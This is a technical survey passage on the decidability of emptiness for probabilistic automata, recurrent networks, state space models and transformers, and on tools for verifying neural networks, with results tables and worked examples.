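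Chadha and colleagues solved the problem for hierarchical automata. Each state of such an automaton has a level, and from any state, each letter leads to at most one state on the same level and otherwise only to higher levels. These automata can model, for example, a server that may fail at random. An algorithm can estimate the upper limit of a hierarchical automaton's acceptance probabilities as precisely as we like, which is impossible for probabilistic automata in general. It can refine the estimate until the upper limit is clearly above or below the threshold, which the promised margin ensures will eventually happen. Each estimate can take doubly exponential time in the size of the automaton.

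### Limiting the number of accepting runs

Some automata are easier to analyse even without a margin because they have few ways to accept each string. A run is a sequence of states that the automaton can pass through with positive probability. The number of accepting runs on a string measures the automaton's ambiguity on that string. For example, the binary-fraction automaton has eight accepting runs on 10101, and the number grows exponentially with length for alternating strings like this one.

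*When are Emptiness and Containment Decidable for Probabilistic Automata?* (Daviaud, Jurdziński and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of an automaton with much less ambiguity. When it reads an a in its start state, it stays there with probability 1/2 and otherwise moves to a non-final state that it never leaves. The first b takes it from the start state to a final state, where it remains. If a string starts with n a's and then a b, the automaton therefore accepts it with probability 1/2ⁿ and has only one accepting run. If we swap final and non-final states, the probability becomes 1 − 1/2ⁿ and there are n accepting runs, one for each a at which the automaton can leave the start state.

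Emptiness is decidable for automata whose number of accepting runs has a fixed upper limit, but Daviaud and colleagues proved that it is undecidable once that number can grow in proportion to the length of the string. The table combines their results with running times from *Decision Questions for Probabilistic Automata on Small Alphabets* (2021). The gap version only requires distinguishing automata that accept some string with a probability above 1/2 + ε from automata that accept none with a probability above 1/2.

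| Accepting runs per string | Emptiness | Gap version |
|---|---|---|
| At most 2 | decidable in quasi-polynomial time | decidable |
| At most a fixed number k | in NP | decidable |
| Limited, but the limit varies between automata | decidable, PSPACE-hard | decidable |
| At most linear or polynomial in the length | undecidable | decidable |
| Exponential in the length | undecidable | undecidable |

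Quasi-polynomial time is slightly longer than polynomial time but much shorter than exponential time.

To solve the gap version for polynomial ambiguity, Daviaud and colleagues change the automaton so that it rejects after N random choices. The new automaton has a limited number of accepting runs, so its emptiness problem is decidable. The change removes only runs with many random choices, which are each very unlikely and too few to have a large total probability. For example, suppose every random choice has two equally likely outcomes and, for each m, at most m + 1 accepting runs involve exactly m choices. The runs with more than 11 choices then have a total probability of at most 14/2¹¹, which is less than 0.01. With exponentially many runs, this total need not become small.

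Unlike a margin, low ambiguity is easy to check. It depends only on which transitions have positive probability, and an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether the number of accepting runs is bounded or grows at most polynomially. But an automaton with low ambiguity can't have the kind of forgetting found in Rote's automaton. If every transition in a seven-state automaton has positive probability, the number of accepting runs grows sevenfold with each letter.

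Bollig's construction preserves the number of accepting runs, because each run of the original automaton corresponds to exactly one run of the automaton with copied states. We can therefore decide whether a network accepts any string if we know it came from an automaton with a limited number of accepting runs. But a trained network normally has negative weights between its hidden units, and its hidden values don't add up to 1, so its weights don't describe an automaton whose runs we could count.

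## What can verification tools for recurrent networks guarantee?

A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved holds, and complete if it can prove every property that holds. The undecidability theorem rules out a verifier that is sound, complete and certain to finish for all ReLU networks and strings of any length. Existing tools therefore limit the length of the input, leave some questions unanswered, or offer guarantees that hold only with high probability. The experiments below date from 2019 to 2023, so their running times are better for comparing methods than for judging how fast the methods would run on today's computers.

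### Complete answers for a fixed number of steps

*Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues, 2019) introduces RNSVerify, a tool for verifying recurrent networks that control an agent. At each step, the network receives an observation of the agent's environment and outputs an action, which changes the environment. The user chooses a fixed number of steps and a property to check, for example that a cart will be within 10 units of the start of its track after five steps.

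RNSVerify unrolls the network and translates the question into a mixed-integer linear program, a list of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. In the usual encoding, a ReLU unit with weighted sum z and value h becomes

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ M·d, h ≤ z + M·(1 − d),

where d must be 0 or 1 and M is larger than the absolute value of z can ever be. If d = 1, the constraints force h to equal z, and if d = 0, they force h to be 0. Further constraints describe the environment, and a final one requires the property to fail. Any solution is a run that violates the property. If there is no solution, the property holds for every run of that length.

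Akintunde and colleagues tested the tool on a network with 16 hidden units that keeps a pendulum upright by pushing it left or right. The pendulum starts upright or leaning slightly to the right, and the tool checked whether it leans no more than an angle ε to the left after n steps. For three steps and ε = π/70, or about 0.045, the tool found a violation. The pendulum started upright and still, and the network kept pushing it left until it leaned 0.046 to the left.

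The running time depends heavily on how the tool unrolls the network. One version multiplies all the observations by the input weights at the start, so each observation takes up 16 numbers until the network uses it. The other version passes the observations along unchanged, so each takes up only two. For eight steps, the first version took between four and twelve minutes per property and the second about 0.7 seconds. With two or three steps, the second version was slower in five of the eight tests, although Akintunde and colleagues, who reported these timings, write that it is faster in all cases.

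Even these complete answers apply only to a linear approximation of the pendulum's nonlinear motion. They also rely on a solver, Gurobi, that rounds numbers and by default treats constraints as satisfied when they are violated by up to 10⁻⁶. The network built earlier for the strict test accepts αβαβ by a margin of only about 10⁻¹⁰, so such a solver could not reliably determine whether the network accepts that string.

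Tran, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability*, avoid unrolling by calculating the set of all hidden states the network can reach at each step. They describe this set with stars. A star consists of a centre and some basis vectors, and it contains every point we can get by adding multiples of the vectors to the centre, as long as the multipliers satisfy given linear constraints. To multiply a star by a weight matrix, we multiply only its centre and vectors, and the constraints stay the same.

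ReLU is harder to handle because a unit's weighted sum can be positive at some points of a star and negative at others. The method then cuts the star in two, leaving the positive part unchanged and setting the unit's value to 0 in the other part. With n hidden units, p outputs and T steps, there can be up to 2^(Tn+p) stars. For a network the size of the pendulum controller, with 16 hidden units and two outputs, this is 2¹³⁰ after eight steps, or about 10³⁹. The actual number can be much smaller, because the method cuts a star only when the weighted sum changes sign within it. Tran and colleagues report that their exact method is ten times as fast as RNSVerify.

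Neither method contradicts the theorem, because the question is decidable for any fixed number of steps. But a proof for eight steps does not cover a ninth. The one-letter network that simulates the five-state Turing machine accepts no string shorter than about 189 million letters, so a complete verifier with a smaller limit would correctly report that the network accepts no string within that limit.

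### Proofs by invariant

The one-line proof that the halving network accepts nothing covers strings of every length because it relies on an invariant, namely that the hidden value always stays below 1. *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) presents RnnVerify, a tool that automates the search for such proofs.

Their first example has one hidden unit, which adds each input to its stored value and applies ReLU. The inputs lie between −3 and 3, and the aim is to prove that the output stays below 16 for five steps. A suitable invariant is that the stored value is at most 3(t − 1) before step t. This holds before the first step, when the stored value is 0. If it holds before step t, the new value is at most 3(t − 1) + 3 = 3t, so it also holds before the next step. The stored value is at most 12 before the fifth step, so the output is at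 most 15.

RnnVerify turns both parts of this argument into questions about a feed-forward network. This network is the same size as the recurrent one, apart from an extra input for the time t. The stored values become inputs that can take any value the invariant allows. An existing verifier for feed-forward networks first checks that each step preserves the invariant, and then that the invariant implies the property.

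To find the invariant, the tool looks for bounds that grow in proportion to time, such as 3(t − 1). With one hidden unit, it can use binary search on the slope. If a step can break the bound, the tool tries a steeper one, and if the bound holds but is too weak to prove the property, it tries a flatter one. With several units, loosening one unit's bound can invalidate another's, so the tool uses a mixed-integer linear program to choose all the bounds together.

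Jacoby and colleagues tested RnnVerify on six networks that identify a speaker from 20 candidates. Each had about 220 neurons, but only two, four or eight units with memory in each recurrent layer. The queries covered 25 inputs and every length from 2 to 20 steps, and allowed each input number to change by up to 0.01. The tool proved 1,919 of the 2,850 queries, or 67%, and gave no verdict on the others. Half the queries took less than 5.4 seconds, but the slowest took 95 minutes. On a smaller network, RnnVerify proved a property for 180 steps in 2.5 seconds, while RNSVerify had not finished after 24 hours.

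Jacoby and colleagues say the 1,919 proofs show that the network is robust around the tested input, but each query tested only whether the label with the second-highest score could overtake the first. One of the other 18 labels might still overtake it. A full proof of robustness needs 19 such queries for each input and length.

The tool also requires a maximum number of steps, although a proof by invariant doesn't need one in principle. Its bounds become looser over time, even if the hidden values stop growing. For the halving network, the lowest slope that works is 1/2, so the invariant is that the hidden value before letter t is at most (t − 1)/2. This gives a bound of 3/4 after the second letter, which is enough for a proof. After the third, the bound is 1, and the proof fails. The constant bound used in the one-line proof works for every length. Jacoby and colleagues likewise found that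 RnnVerify could generally prove fewer properties for longer inputs, and suggested using more expressive invariants. *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks via Reachability Analysis*, by Zhang, Shinn and colleagues, which they cite, uses polytopes (shapes with flat faces) as invariants for networks that model decision-making.

More expressive invariants can't solve the problem completely, even if we allow every invariant that we can write in linear real arithmetic. An algorithm can check each candidate, so if every ReLU network with an empty language had such an invariant, emptiness would be semi-decidable, which it is not. Some networks therefore accept no strings even though no invariant of this kind can prove it.

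In *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2023) apply the same idea to agents that run forever. To prove that a condition always holds, their algorithm collects the actions the network could ever take. It then checks that if the condition holds before any of these actions, it still holds afterward. If the condition also holds at the start, it holds forever.

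They claim only that this algorithm is sound, and report no experiments. It can fail to prove true properties because it combines every permitted state with every possible action, including combinations that never occur. For example, if a controller pushes a pendulum left only when the pendulum leans right, the algorithm still considers a left push when the pendulum leans left, and the proof may fail for that reason alone.

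Hosseini and Lomuscio describe the collected actions as exactly those the network can take. No algorithm can calculate this set for every ReLU network, because it could then be used to decide whether a network ever produces a given output. A sound proof, however, only needs a set that includes every possible action, even if it also includes actions the network can't take.

### Deliberately overestimating what the network can do

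For a fixed input length, we can save time by computing a set that contains all the reachable states but is simpler than the exact set. If no state in this larger set leads to a bad output, the property holds for that length. Otherwise the check is inconclusive, because the states that lead to a bad output may not be reachable.

For example, suppose a unit's weighted sum z lies between −1 and 1. The graph of ReLU is a bent line, so the exact star method has to split its sets. The usual approximation replaces the bent line with a triangle, given by h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ (z + 1)/2, where h is the unit's output. This needs only one set, but when z is 0, it allows any h from 0 to 1/2, although the true value is 0. In a recurrent network, this error enters the next step, where new errors add to it.

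Tran and colleagues report that their approximate method is 100 to 5,000 times as fast as earlier tools. *StarV*, by Tran, Choi and colleagues, presents a newer star-based tool for verifying neural networks and the physical systems they control. This tool adds quantitative checks to the usual yes-or-no ones.

Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), a widely used kind of recurrent network, are harder to approximate than ReLU networks. They control their memory by multiplying values together, so verifiers have to approximate functions such as σ(x)·tanh(y). The graph of this function is a curved surface, and a verifier needs one plane below it and another above it.

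*Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) presents PROVER, a tool that finds these planes in two stages. To get the lower plane, it first picks 100 random points (x, y) in the range of possible inputs and uses linear programming to fit a plane as closely as possible below the surface at those points. The plane may still rise above the surface between them. The largest such error can only occur at a corner of the range or where certain derivatives are 0, so the tool calculates the error at all these places and lowers the plane by the largest error.

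The plane that fits one function best isn't always the best for the whole proof. PROVER therefore calculates five planes for each function, using points from different parts of the range, and takes a weighted average of them. If all the planes lie below the surface, their average does too, so the tool can choose the weights freely. It adjusts them by gradient descent, the method normally used to train networks, to make the final bound as strong as possible. In a small example by Ryou and colleagues, the first planes gave a lower bound of −0.11 on the correct label's score minus the other label's, which was too weak to prove that the correct label wins. Adjusting the weights raised the bound to 0.01, which proves that it does.

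The table gives some of the results. Its last column is the percentage of correctly labelled inputs for which PROVER proved that no permitted change alters the label.

| Task | LSTM layers × units | Accuracy | Permitted change | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken words, 35 labels | 2 × 50 | 80% | −110 dB | 75% |
| Spoken words, 35 labels | 2 × 50 | 80% | −100 dB | 46% |
| Handwritten digits, read in 4 slices | 1 × 32 | 96.1% | 0.01 per pixel | 91% |
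| Handwritten digits, read in 7 slices | 1 × 32 | 96.5% | 0.01 per pixel | 63% |

PROVER proved 91% of the cases with four slices but only 63% with seven, because the approximation errors add up from step to step. The size of the network matters less than the number of steps. With 128 units instead of 32, PROVER proved 95% of the four-slice cases.

The permitted changes to the speech recordings are extremely small. A change of −100 dB is at most 1/100,000 of the loudest value in the recording. A standard 16-bit recording stores values in steps of about 1/33,000 of the largest value the format allows, so a permitted change is smaller than one step. If the altered recording must be a 16-bit file, these proofs do not rule out any attacks. For a network that recognises spoken digits, Ryou and colleagues also tested changes of up to −70 dB, which is about ten steps at full volume.

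PROVER was much faster than POPQORN, an earlier tool for LSTMs. In tests that changed the first of seven image slices, POPQORN took 2,160 seconds per image, while PROVER took 348 with adjusted weights and 65 without. Ryou and colleagues also applied PROVER to a network that recognises human activities from motion sensors. The network has four layers of 256 units, and so more than 1.8 million weights. A test at this size is useful because, as Bollig notes, networks can have millions of parameters, and he calls scalability an essential criterion for verification methods.

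PROVER can handle sigmoids and tanh without solving Tarski's exponential function problem because it doesn't need exact answers. It doesn't contradict the undecidability theorem, because each proof covers only variants of one fixed-length input and because the tool may fail to prove a true property.

### Testing random strings

We can also test the network on random strings and check whether it breaks a rule. To choose a string, we stop with a fixed probability p before each letter and otherwise add a random letter, which gives an average length of 1/p − 1. If the network never breaks the rule in many tests, it probably does so only rarely.

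We can calculate how many tests are enough. Suppose the network breaks the rule on a random string with probability at least ε. The probability that N independent tests all miss this is at most (1 − ε)^N, which is less than e^(−εN). To make it at most γ, we need

N ≥ ln(1/γ)/ε.

For ε = γ = 0.0005, this is 15,202 strings. This type of guarantee is usually called "probably approximately correct". "Approximately" refers to ε, the error rate we tolerate, and "probably" refers to γ, the risk that a network with a higher error rate passes.

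*Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2022) gives a different formula for the number of random tests, ln(2/γ)/(2ε²), which requires 16.6 million strings for the same ε and γ. This many tests would let us estimate the error rate to within ε, however high it is. We need far fewer just to detect that the rate is at least ε.

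### Learning an automaton that imitates the network

Random testing doesn't use what the network did on earlier strings. Khmelnitsky and colleagues use this information to build a surrogate, a finite automaton that behaves like the network on the strings tried so far. The rule is also a finite automaton, so an algorithm can decide exactly whether every string the surrogate accepts obeys the rule.

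The surrogate comes from L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* learns an automaton by asking whether particular strings belong to a language, and in this case the network provides the answers by accepting or rejecting each string. Once L* has proposed a surrogate, the method proceeds as follows:

- If the surrogate accepts a string that breaks the rule, the method runs the network on that string. If the network accepts it too, this is a real violation. If not, the surrogate was wrong, and L* uses the string to improve it.
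- If every string that the surrogate accepts obeys the rule, the method tests random strings to see whether the network accepts any that the surrogate rejects. If it finds one, L* improves the surrogate. Otherwise, the method reports that the network satisfies the rule.

Every violation the method reports is real, because the network itself has accepted the string. If it reports that the network satisfies the rule, that result has only the statistical guarantee. The method may also run forever, because there may be no finite automaton that matches the network exactly.

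Each improved surrogate requires a new round of random tests, and each round is another chance to miss an error, so each round uses more strings than the last. After n earlier rounds, the next one uses (ln(1/γ) + (n + 1)·ln 2)/ε strings, which is 16,588 in the first round and 29,065 in the tenth for the values above. This limits the risk of missing an error to γ/2 in the first round, γ/4 in the second and so on, for a total of at most γ.

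Khmelnitsky and colleagues compared three methods on 30 networks they had trained to imitate random automata with up to 30 states and five letters. They checked 138 rules, with a limit of ten minutes each.

| Method | Average time | Violations found | Average length of violation | Average number of strings tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 92 s | 122 | 111 letters | 286,063 |
| Learn a complete surrogate, then check it | 444 s | 30 | 7 letters | 3,701,916 |
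| Check each surrogate while learning | 21 s | 109 | 11 letters | 28,318 |

Checking each surrogate immediately was the fastest method, but random testing found 13 more violations. The networks broke at least 122 of the 138 rules, so the experiment mostly measures how well the methods find errors and provides little evidence about how reliable their positive verdicts are.

Short violations make errors easier to understand. For example, one network wrongly accepted abcee. In the surrogate, the letters abce formed a loop, so Khmelnitsky and colleagues repeated them up to 100 times before the final e, and the network wrongly accepted all 100 strings. They found similar patterns for 81 of the 109 violations.

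They also tested networks that recognise possible chains of infection, using records of who met whom in places such as a hospital and a school. In all seven cases, checking surrogates while learning found a two-letter violation, in which the network accepted a contact between two people who had never met. This took 0.4 seconds on average, compared with eleven minutes for learning a complete surrogate first. Random testing was almost as fast. Its violations were longer on average, mainly because one had 71 letters.

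### Learning the violations directly

We can also learn an automaton for the violations, the strings that the network accepts although they break the rule. Khmelnitsky and colleagues attribute this approach to Mayr, Visca and Yovine. The algorithm tests whether a string is a violation by running the network on it and checking it against the rule. The rule can be one that a finite automaton can't check, such as a requirement that every opening bracket has a matching closing bracket.

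*On the fly Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks through Automata Learning* explains that the guarantees depend on the result. If the learned automaton accepts nothing, there is an upper bound on the probability that the network breaks the rule. If it accepts something, the network certainly breaks the rule. In L*, this is certain because a state can be final only if some string that leads to it has already been found to be a violation. The other strings that the automaton accepts are only predicted violations, but they can show what the violations have in common.

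Learning may never finish here either, because there may be no finite automaton that recognises exactly the set of violations. In earlier work on extracting automata from networks, Mayr and Yovine dealt with this by limiting the number of states and the length of the strings.

### What a statistical guarantee leaves out

A statistical guarantee depends on how we choose the strings. Suppose we stop before each letter with probability 0.01, so that strings average 99 letters. The probability of drawing a string with 757 or more letters is then just under 0.0005. A network could misclassify all of these strings and still meet the guarantee for ε = 0.0005.

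Short strings can be just as unlikely. For a phishing filter with an alphabet of 95 symbols, the probability that four random characters spell "http" is about 1 in 81 million. Even in a random text of 1,500 characters, the probability that "http" appears anywhere is below 0.00002. A filter could therefore misclassify every text that contains "http", including most emails with a full web address, and still satisfy the guarantee. We could test the filter on real emails instead, but attackers can write emails unlike any in the sample.

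The choice of strings also affects how many errors the tests find. Khmelnitsky and colleagues' method found 109 violations when it used the surrogate to generate the test strings, 94 with purely random strings, and only 30 with strings that put the network's output close to the threshold. If all the tests pass, the guarantee applies only to the distribution the strings were drawn from.

The same problem arises when we test whether small changes to a string can alter the verdict. Khmelnitsky and colleagues call a network robust if the changed strings that get the wrong verdict have a total probability below ε among all strings. Taken literally, this definition is far too easy to satisfy. A string of 50 letters over a two-letter alphabet has about 2.4 million variants with up to five substitutions. These make up about two billionths of all strings of that length, so every network would pass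 with ε = 0.01, the value used in their experiments.

It makes more sense to measure the probability among the variants alone, and the random tests did choose strings from this group. But a low error rate can still leave many errors, and an attacker needs to find only one. A string of 500 letters has about 258 billion variants with up to five substitutions. If all are equally likely, an error rate just below 1% would mean that more than two billion get the wrong verdict.

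Statistical guarantees are compatible with the undecidability theorem because they allow exceptions, while a single accepted string is enough to make a network's language nonempty. The network that first accepts a string after 189 million letters would pass the random tests almost every time. If we generate each test string by stopping before each letter with probability 0.01, the probability that it is long enough to be accepted is below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰.

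## Do transformers, state space models and neural controllers meet the same limit?

The undecidability theorem concerns recurrent networks, but most large language models are transformers, some are state space models, and the networks that steer machines are often feed-forward. With exact arithmetic and no limit on length, no algorithm can decide for every state space model whether it accepts any string. The same holds for transformers that average over a text. For transformers that copy from one position instead of averaging, the question is decidable, but the algorithm can need an enormous amount of memory. The corresponding question about feed-forward controllers is also undecidable.

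### Feed-forward controllers in a loop

A feed-forward ReLU network computes its output in one pass, and an algorithm can decide whether any input leads to a given kind of output. A neural controller runs its network repeatedly. At each step, it reads the state x of a physical system, called the plant, and computes a control signal N(x). The plant then moves to a new state P(x, N(x)), which is the network's next input.

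Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) prove in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* that no algorithm can decide whether a neural-network control system can ever get from a given set of starting states to a given set of bad states. This holds even if the plant only adopts the control signal as its new state.

The proof turns a two-counter machine, for which halting is undecidable, into a network. The machine's program is a numbered list of instructions: add 1 to a counter, subtract 1, jump to another line if a counter is 0, or stop. The current line and the two counters describe the machine completely, and the network computes the next three numbers from the current three. A few ReLU units can test whether the current line x is line ℓ, because for whole numbers

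ReLU(ReLU(x − ℓ + 1) − 2·ReLU(x − ℓ))

is 1 if x = ℓ and 0 otherwise. Each instruction except "stop" has its own part of the network, which carries out the instruction if its line is current and otherwise returns the three numbers unchanged. The output layer adds up the results. If there are p parts, p − 1 of them return the old numbers, so subtracting the old numbers p − 1 times leaves the new ones.

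Suppose line 0 adds 1 to the first counter, line 1 jumps back to line 0 if the second counter is 0, and line 2 stops. Starting from (0, 0, 0), the network produces (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0), (1, 2, 0), (0, 2, 0) and so on. It never reaches line 2, and it never repeats a state because the first counter keeps growing.

The loop takes the place of recurrence, with the plant's state acting as the hidden state. Each pass through the loop is like reading one letter from a one-letter alphabet, so with a single starting state, the only unknown is when, if ever, the system reaches a bad state. Schilling and Zimmermann note that Hyötyniemi had already encoded two-counter machines in recurrent ReLU networks in 1996, and they describe their own encoding as mainly of pedagogical value.

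Their network has three inputs, three outputs, six hidden layers and whole-number weights, and its layers get wider as the program gets longer. One hidden layer is enough if the network can have more inputs and outputs. The old layers are placed side by side in one wide layer, and each passes its result to the next through the loop. The new network needs seven passes through the loop to do what the original does in one, and a 1 that moves around a ring of seven positions marks the passes whose result counts.

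We can still find any failure by checking one step, then two, and so on, if we can check each number of steps exactly. When there are infinitely many starting states, we can't do this by running the system from each one. Schilling and Zimmermann show that this search works if finite automata can describe the plant's behaviour on binary expansions of real numbers. This covers plants that switch between several linear rules, which can model adaptive cruise control, for example.

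For the trivial plant, the problem with a limited number of steps is decidable but hard, because it is the same problem that Bournez and colleagues studied for repeatedly applied ReLU networks. Finite precision also makes the problem decidable, as it does for recurrent networks. In the example, with 32-bit floating-point numbers, the first counter gets stuck at 16,777,216 because adding 1 no longer changes it.

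### State space models

A state space model also carries a vector h from letter to letter, but each layer updates it without an activation function:

new h = G·h + v.

The matrix G and the vector v can depend on the layer's current input. A small ReLU network then computes the layer's output from h and that input, and the output goes to the next layer. Because ReLU is used only to compute the output, it can't set negative values to zero inside the recurrence as it does in Elman's design.

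*The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (Alsmann and Lange, 2025) proves that it is undecidable whether a state space model accepts any string, even if the model is both time-invariant and diagonal. In a time-invariant model, G is the same for every input. In a diagonal model, such as Mamba, G can vary with the input but has zeros off the diagonal, so each entry of h has its own multiplier.

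The proof again uses two-counter machines, which they call Minsky machines. This time the string describes the run, and the model only checks it. Each letter names an action and the state that the machine enters. For the three-step machine used earlier, the model computes the following:

| Letter | Left counter | Right counter | Previous state | Errors so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t, add 1 to left | 1 | 0 | s | 0 |
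| u, add 1 to right | 1 | 1 | t | 0 |
| H, subtract 1 from left | 0 | 1 | u | 0 |

The first layer calculates the counters using only addition. The second recovers the previous state and checks whether the machine's rules allow the step, including whether a counter has fallen below 0 or failed a test for 0. The third adds up the errors. The model accepts if the total is 0 and the last state is the halting state, so it accepts some string if and only if the machine halts.

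To recover the previous state, the second layer keeps a value h for each bit of the state's code and, when the current bit is x, replaces h with h/4 + x. If the current bit is 0, the new h is at most 1/12 when the previous bit was 0 and at least 1/4 when it was 1. If the current bit is 1, these bounds are 13/12 and 5/4. These gaps let a ReLU network read the previous bit exactly, just as Siegelmann and Sontag's network can read the top of a stack.

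After n letters, no counter exceeds n, so the model needs only about log₂ n bits of precision, or 20 bits for a million letters. Alsmann and Lange conclude that the problem remains undecidable even if the precision grows only logarithmically with the length of the string. The networks built from Post's problem need far more precision.

Limiting the length of the string or fixing the number of bits makes the problem decidable. The table uses one new class, EXPSPACE, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with exponential memory.

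| Restriction | Diagonal models | Time-invariant models |
|---|---|---|
| Length limit in unary | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Length limit in binary | PSPACE-hard, in NEXP | NP-hard, in NEXP |
| Constant number of bits, at least 6 | PSPACE-complete | in PSPACE |
| Number of bits in unary | PSPACE-complete | NP-hard, in PSPACE |
| Number of bits in binary | PSPACE-hard, in EXPSPACE | NP-hard, in EXPSPACE |

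The NP-hardness proof uses a puzzle about adding up columns of numbers. A simple case is whether some of the numbers 3, 5 and 8 add up to 11. Each letter in a string stands for one number, and the model accepts the string if its numbers add up to the target and no letter occurs twice.

The proof of PSPACE-hardness needs a multiplier that depends on the letter. To check that only a's have followed the last c, for example, a diagonal model can store a 1 when it reads c, multiply it by 1 for each a, and multiply it by 0 for any other letter. A time-invariant layer has the same multiplier for every letter. Alsmann and Lange leave open whether this makes the problem easier for time-invariant models or a different proof would establish PSPACE-hardness for them too.

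### Transformers that average

A transformer encoder gives each position in the string a vector and sends all the vectors through a fixed number of layers, without passing a state from letter to letter. For each position, a layer computes a score for every position in the string, turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, and takes the weighted average of the vectors. This averaging step is called attention. The layer then feeds the average and the position's own vector into a small ReLU network. The weights can come from softmax or from hardmax, which divides the weight equally among the positions with the highest score. The output comes from the vector at the last position.

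The problem can be undecidable even for a network without a loop, because a few layers can check a record of any length in parallel. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange proved this in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) with a tiling problem. No algorithm can decide whether tiles can be laid in rows of one, two, three and more tiles so that neighbouring tiles match, the first tile is a given one and some row ends with another given tile.

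The string lists the tiles row by row. Two layers work out each tile's row and column from its position, a third compares the tile with its neighbours, and a fourth combines the results. If we number the rows from 0, the tile above the one at position k in row i is at position k + i + 1. For instance, position 3 is the last tile of row 1, and the tile above it is at position 5. The transformer accepts exactly the correct tilings.

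This proof uses hardmax and an unusual position encoding that supplies both the position i and the sum 0 + 1 + … + i. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange left open whether the result also holds for softmax. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025) answered this in *The Counting Power of Transformers* by proving that it is undecidable whether a softmax transformer with two attention layers accepts any string, even if it has no information about positions. Such a transformer can't distinguish ab from ba, so only the number of times each letter occurs can matter.

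Their proof starts from Hilbert's tenth problem, which is to decide whether a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution in whole numbers. Yuri Matiyasevich, building on work by Julia Robinson, Martin Davis and Hilary Putnam, proved that no algorithm can do this for every equation. Each unknown in the equation becomes the count of one letter in an input string. For the equation x² − 2y² = 1, let x be the number of a's and y the number of b's. The string aaabb then represents the solution x = 3, y = 2, since 9 − 8 = 1.

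The transformer multiplies by averaging. Every string ends with an extra marker, so aaabb has six positions. If all the scores are equal, attention takes a plain average, under softmax as well as hardmax. The calculation of x² then goes as follows:

1. The first attention layer averages a number that is 1 at each a and 0 elsewhere. Every position now has the value 3/6.
2. ReLU units keep this value at the a's and replace it by 0 elsewhere, with the same kind of gate as in Bollig's network.
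3. The second attention layer averages again. Three of the six positions hold 3/6, so the result is 9/36, which is x² divided by the square of the number of positions.

The transformer obtains y²/36 = 4/36 and the constant term 1/36 in the same way. It can then compute (x² − 2y² − 1)/36, which is 0 for this string. A few more ReLU units check that the whole number x² − 2y² − 1 is greater than −1 and less than 1.

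Two layers are enough for every polynomial equation, because we can replace higher powers with extra unknowns. For example, x³ becomes x·z with the added equation z = x². One layer is not enough. All the scores are equal, so no exponentials appear in the results and the difficulty with Tarski's problem does not arise. Logarithmic precision is again enough for undecidability in both proofs.

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange also proved that the problem is decidable under several restrictions. If the length of the string is limited, the problem is NP-complete when the limit is written in unary and NEXP-complete when it is written in binary. If the transformer computes with a fixed number of bits and its position codes repeat after a fixed period, the problem is in NEXP, because a transformer of this kind that accepts any string also accepts one of at most exponential length, which we can obtain by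 cutting pieces out of a longer one. With a fixed number of bits and arbitrary position codes, the problem is decidable and NEXP-hard.

### Transformers that copy from one position

Unique hard attention gives all the weight to the position with the highest score. If several positions tie, a fixed rule picks the leftmost or the rightmost. A mask can restrict the choice to earlier positions.

Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) proved in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* that emptiness is decidable for these transformers, even with exact arithmetic and strings of any length. With a two-letter alphabet, only two different vectors can occur before the first layer. Each layer combines a position's own vector with one copied vector, or with zeros if the mask leaves nothing to copy. So at most 2 · 3 = 6 different vectors can occur after the first layer and 6 · 7 = 42 after the second, however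 long the string is. An average, by contrast, can take infinitely many values, because the proportion of a's in a string can be any fraction between 0 and 1.

Emptiness for these transformers is EXPSPACE-complete, and so is deciding whether two of them accept the same strings. Both results also hold if the transformers store every number in a fixed number of bits. No algorithm can solve an EXPSPACE-complete problem with only polynomial memory, whereas polynomial memory is enough for recurrent networks with rounded values.

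The hardness proof uses another tiling problem, in which each row has 2^N tiles and there can be any number of rows. The string lists the tiles, each preceded by its column number in binary. For N = 4, a row has the form 0000a#0001b#0010c# and so on, up to 1111. The transformer can check that each column number is one more than the last by attending to the most recent earlier #. It can find a tile's neighbour in the previous row by attending to the most recent earlier tile with the same column number. A transformer of size polynomial in N can therefore check a grid whose width is exponential in N.

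Such a grid can record a Turing machine that counts through all the binary numbers with 2^N digits. The shortest accepted string then has at least 2^(2^N) letters. For N = 10, that minimum length is a 309-digit number.

The encoders that Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange placed in NEXP have no mask and average over ties, so they can't use attention this way to pick out the latest match. Even with unique hard attention, the problem drops to NEXP if every layer must choose the leftmost match among the earlier positions. Bergsträßer and colleagues describe their results as about fixed-precision transformers, but they leave fixed-precision softmax transformers to future work.

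These transformers are harder to check than rounded recurrent networks, although they recognise fewer languages. For example, they can't recognise the language of even-length strings of a's, which a small recurrent network can. But they can describe some languages so compactly that any recurrent network for the same language must be exponentially larger.

### Checking programs that count

C-RASP lies between these cases. It is a small programming language that researchers use as a model of what softmax transformers can learn. A C-RASP program can count the earlier positions that satisfy a condition and compare such counts. To recognise balanced brackets, for instance, it checks that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones and that the totals are equal at the end. According to *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026), C-RASP can express everything that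 fixed-precision transformers can, and more.

It is undecidable whether a C-RASP program accepts any string, but Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, built a tool that often succeeds. It translates programs into Lustre, a language for embedded systems, and passes them to an existing verifier, Kind 2. The translation turns each count into a variable that is updated at every letter, so the translated program has a recurrent state even though the original models a transformer.

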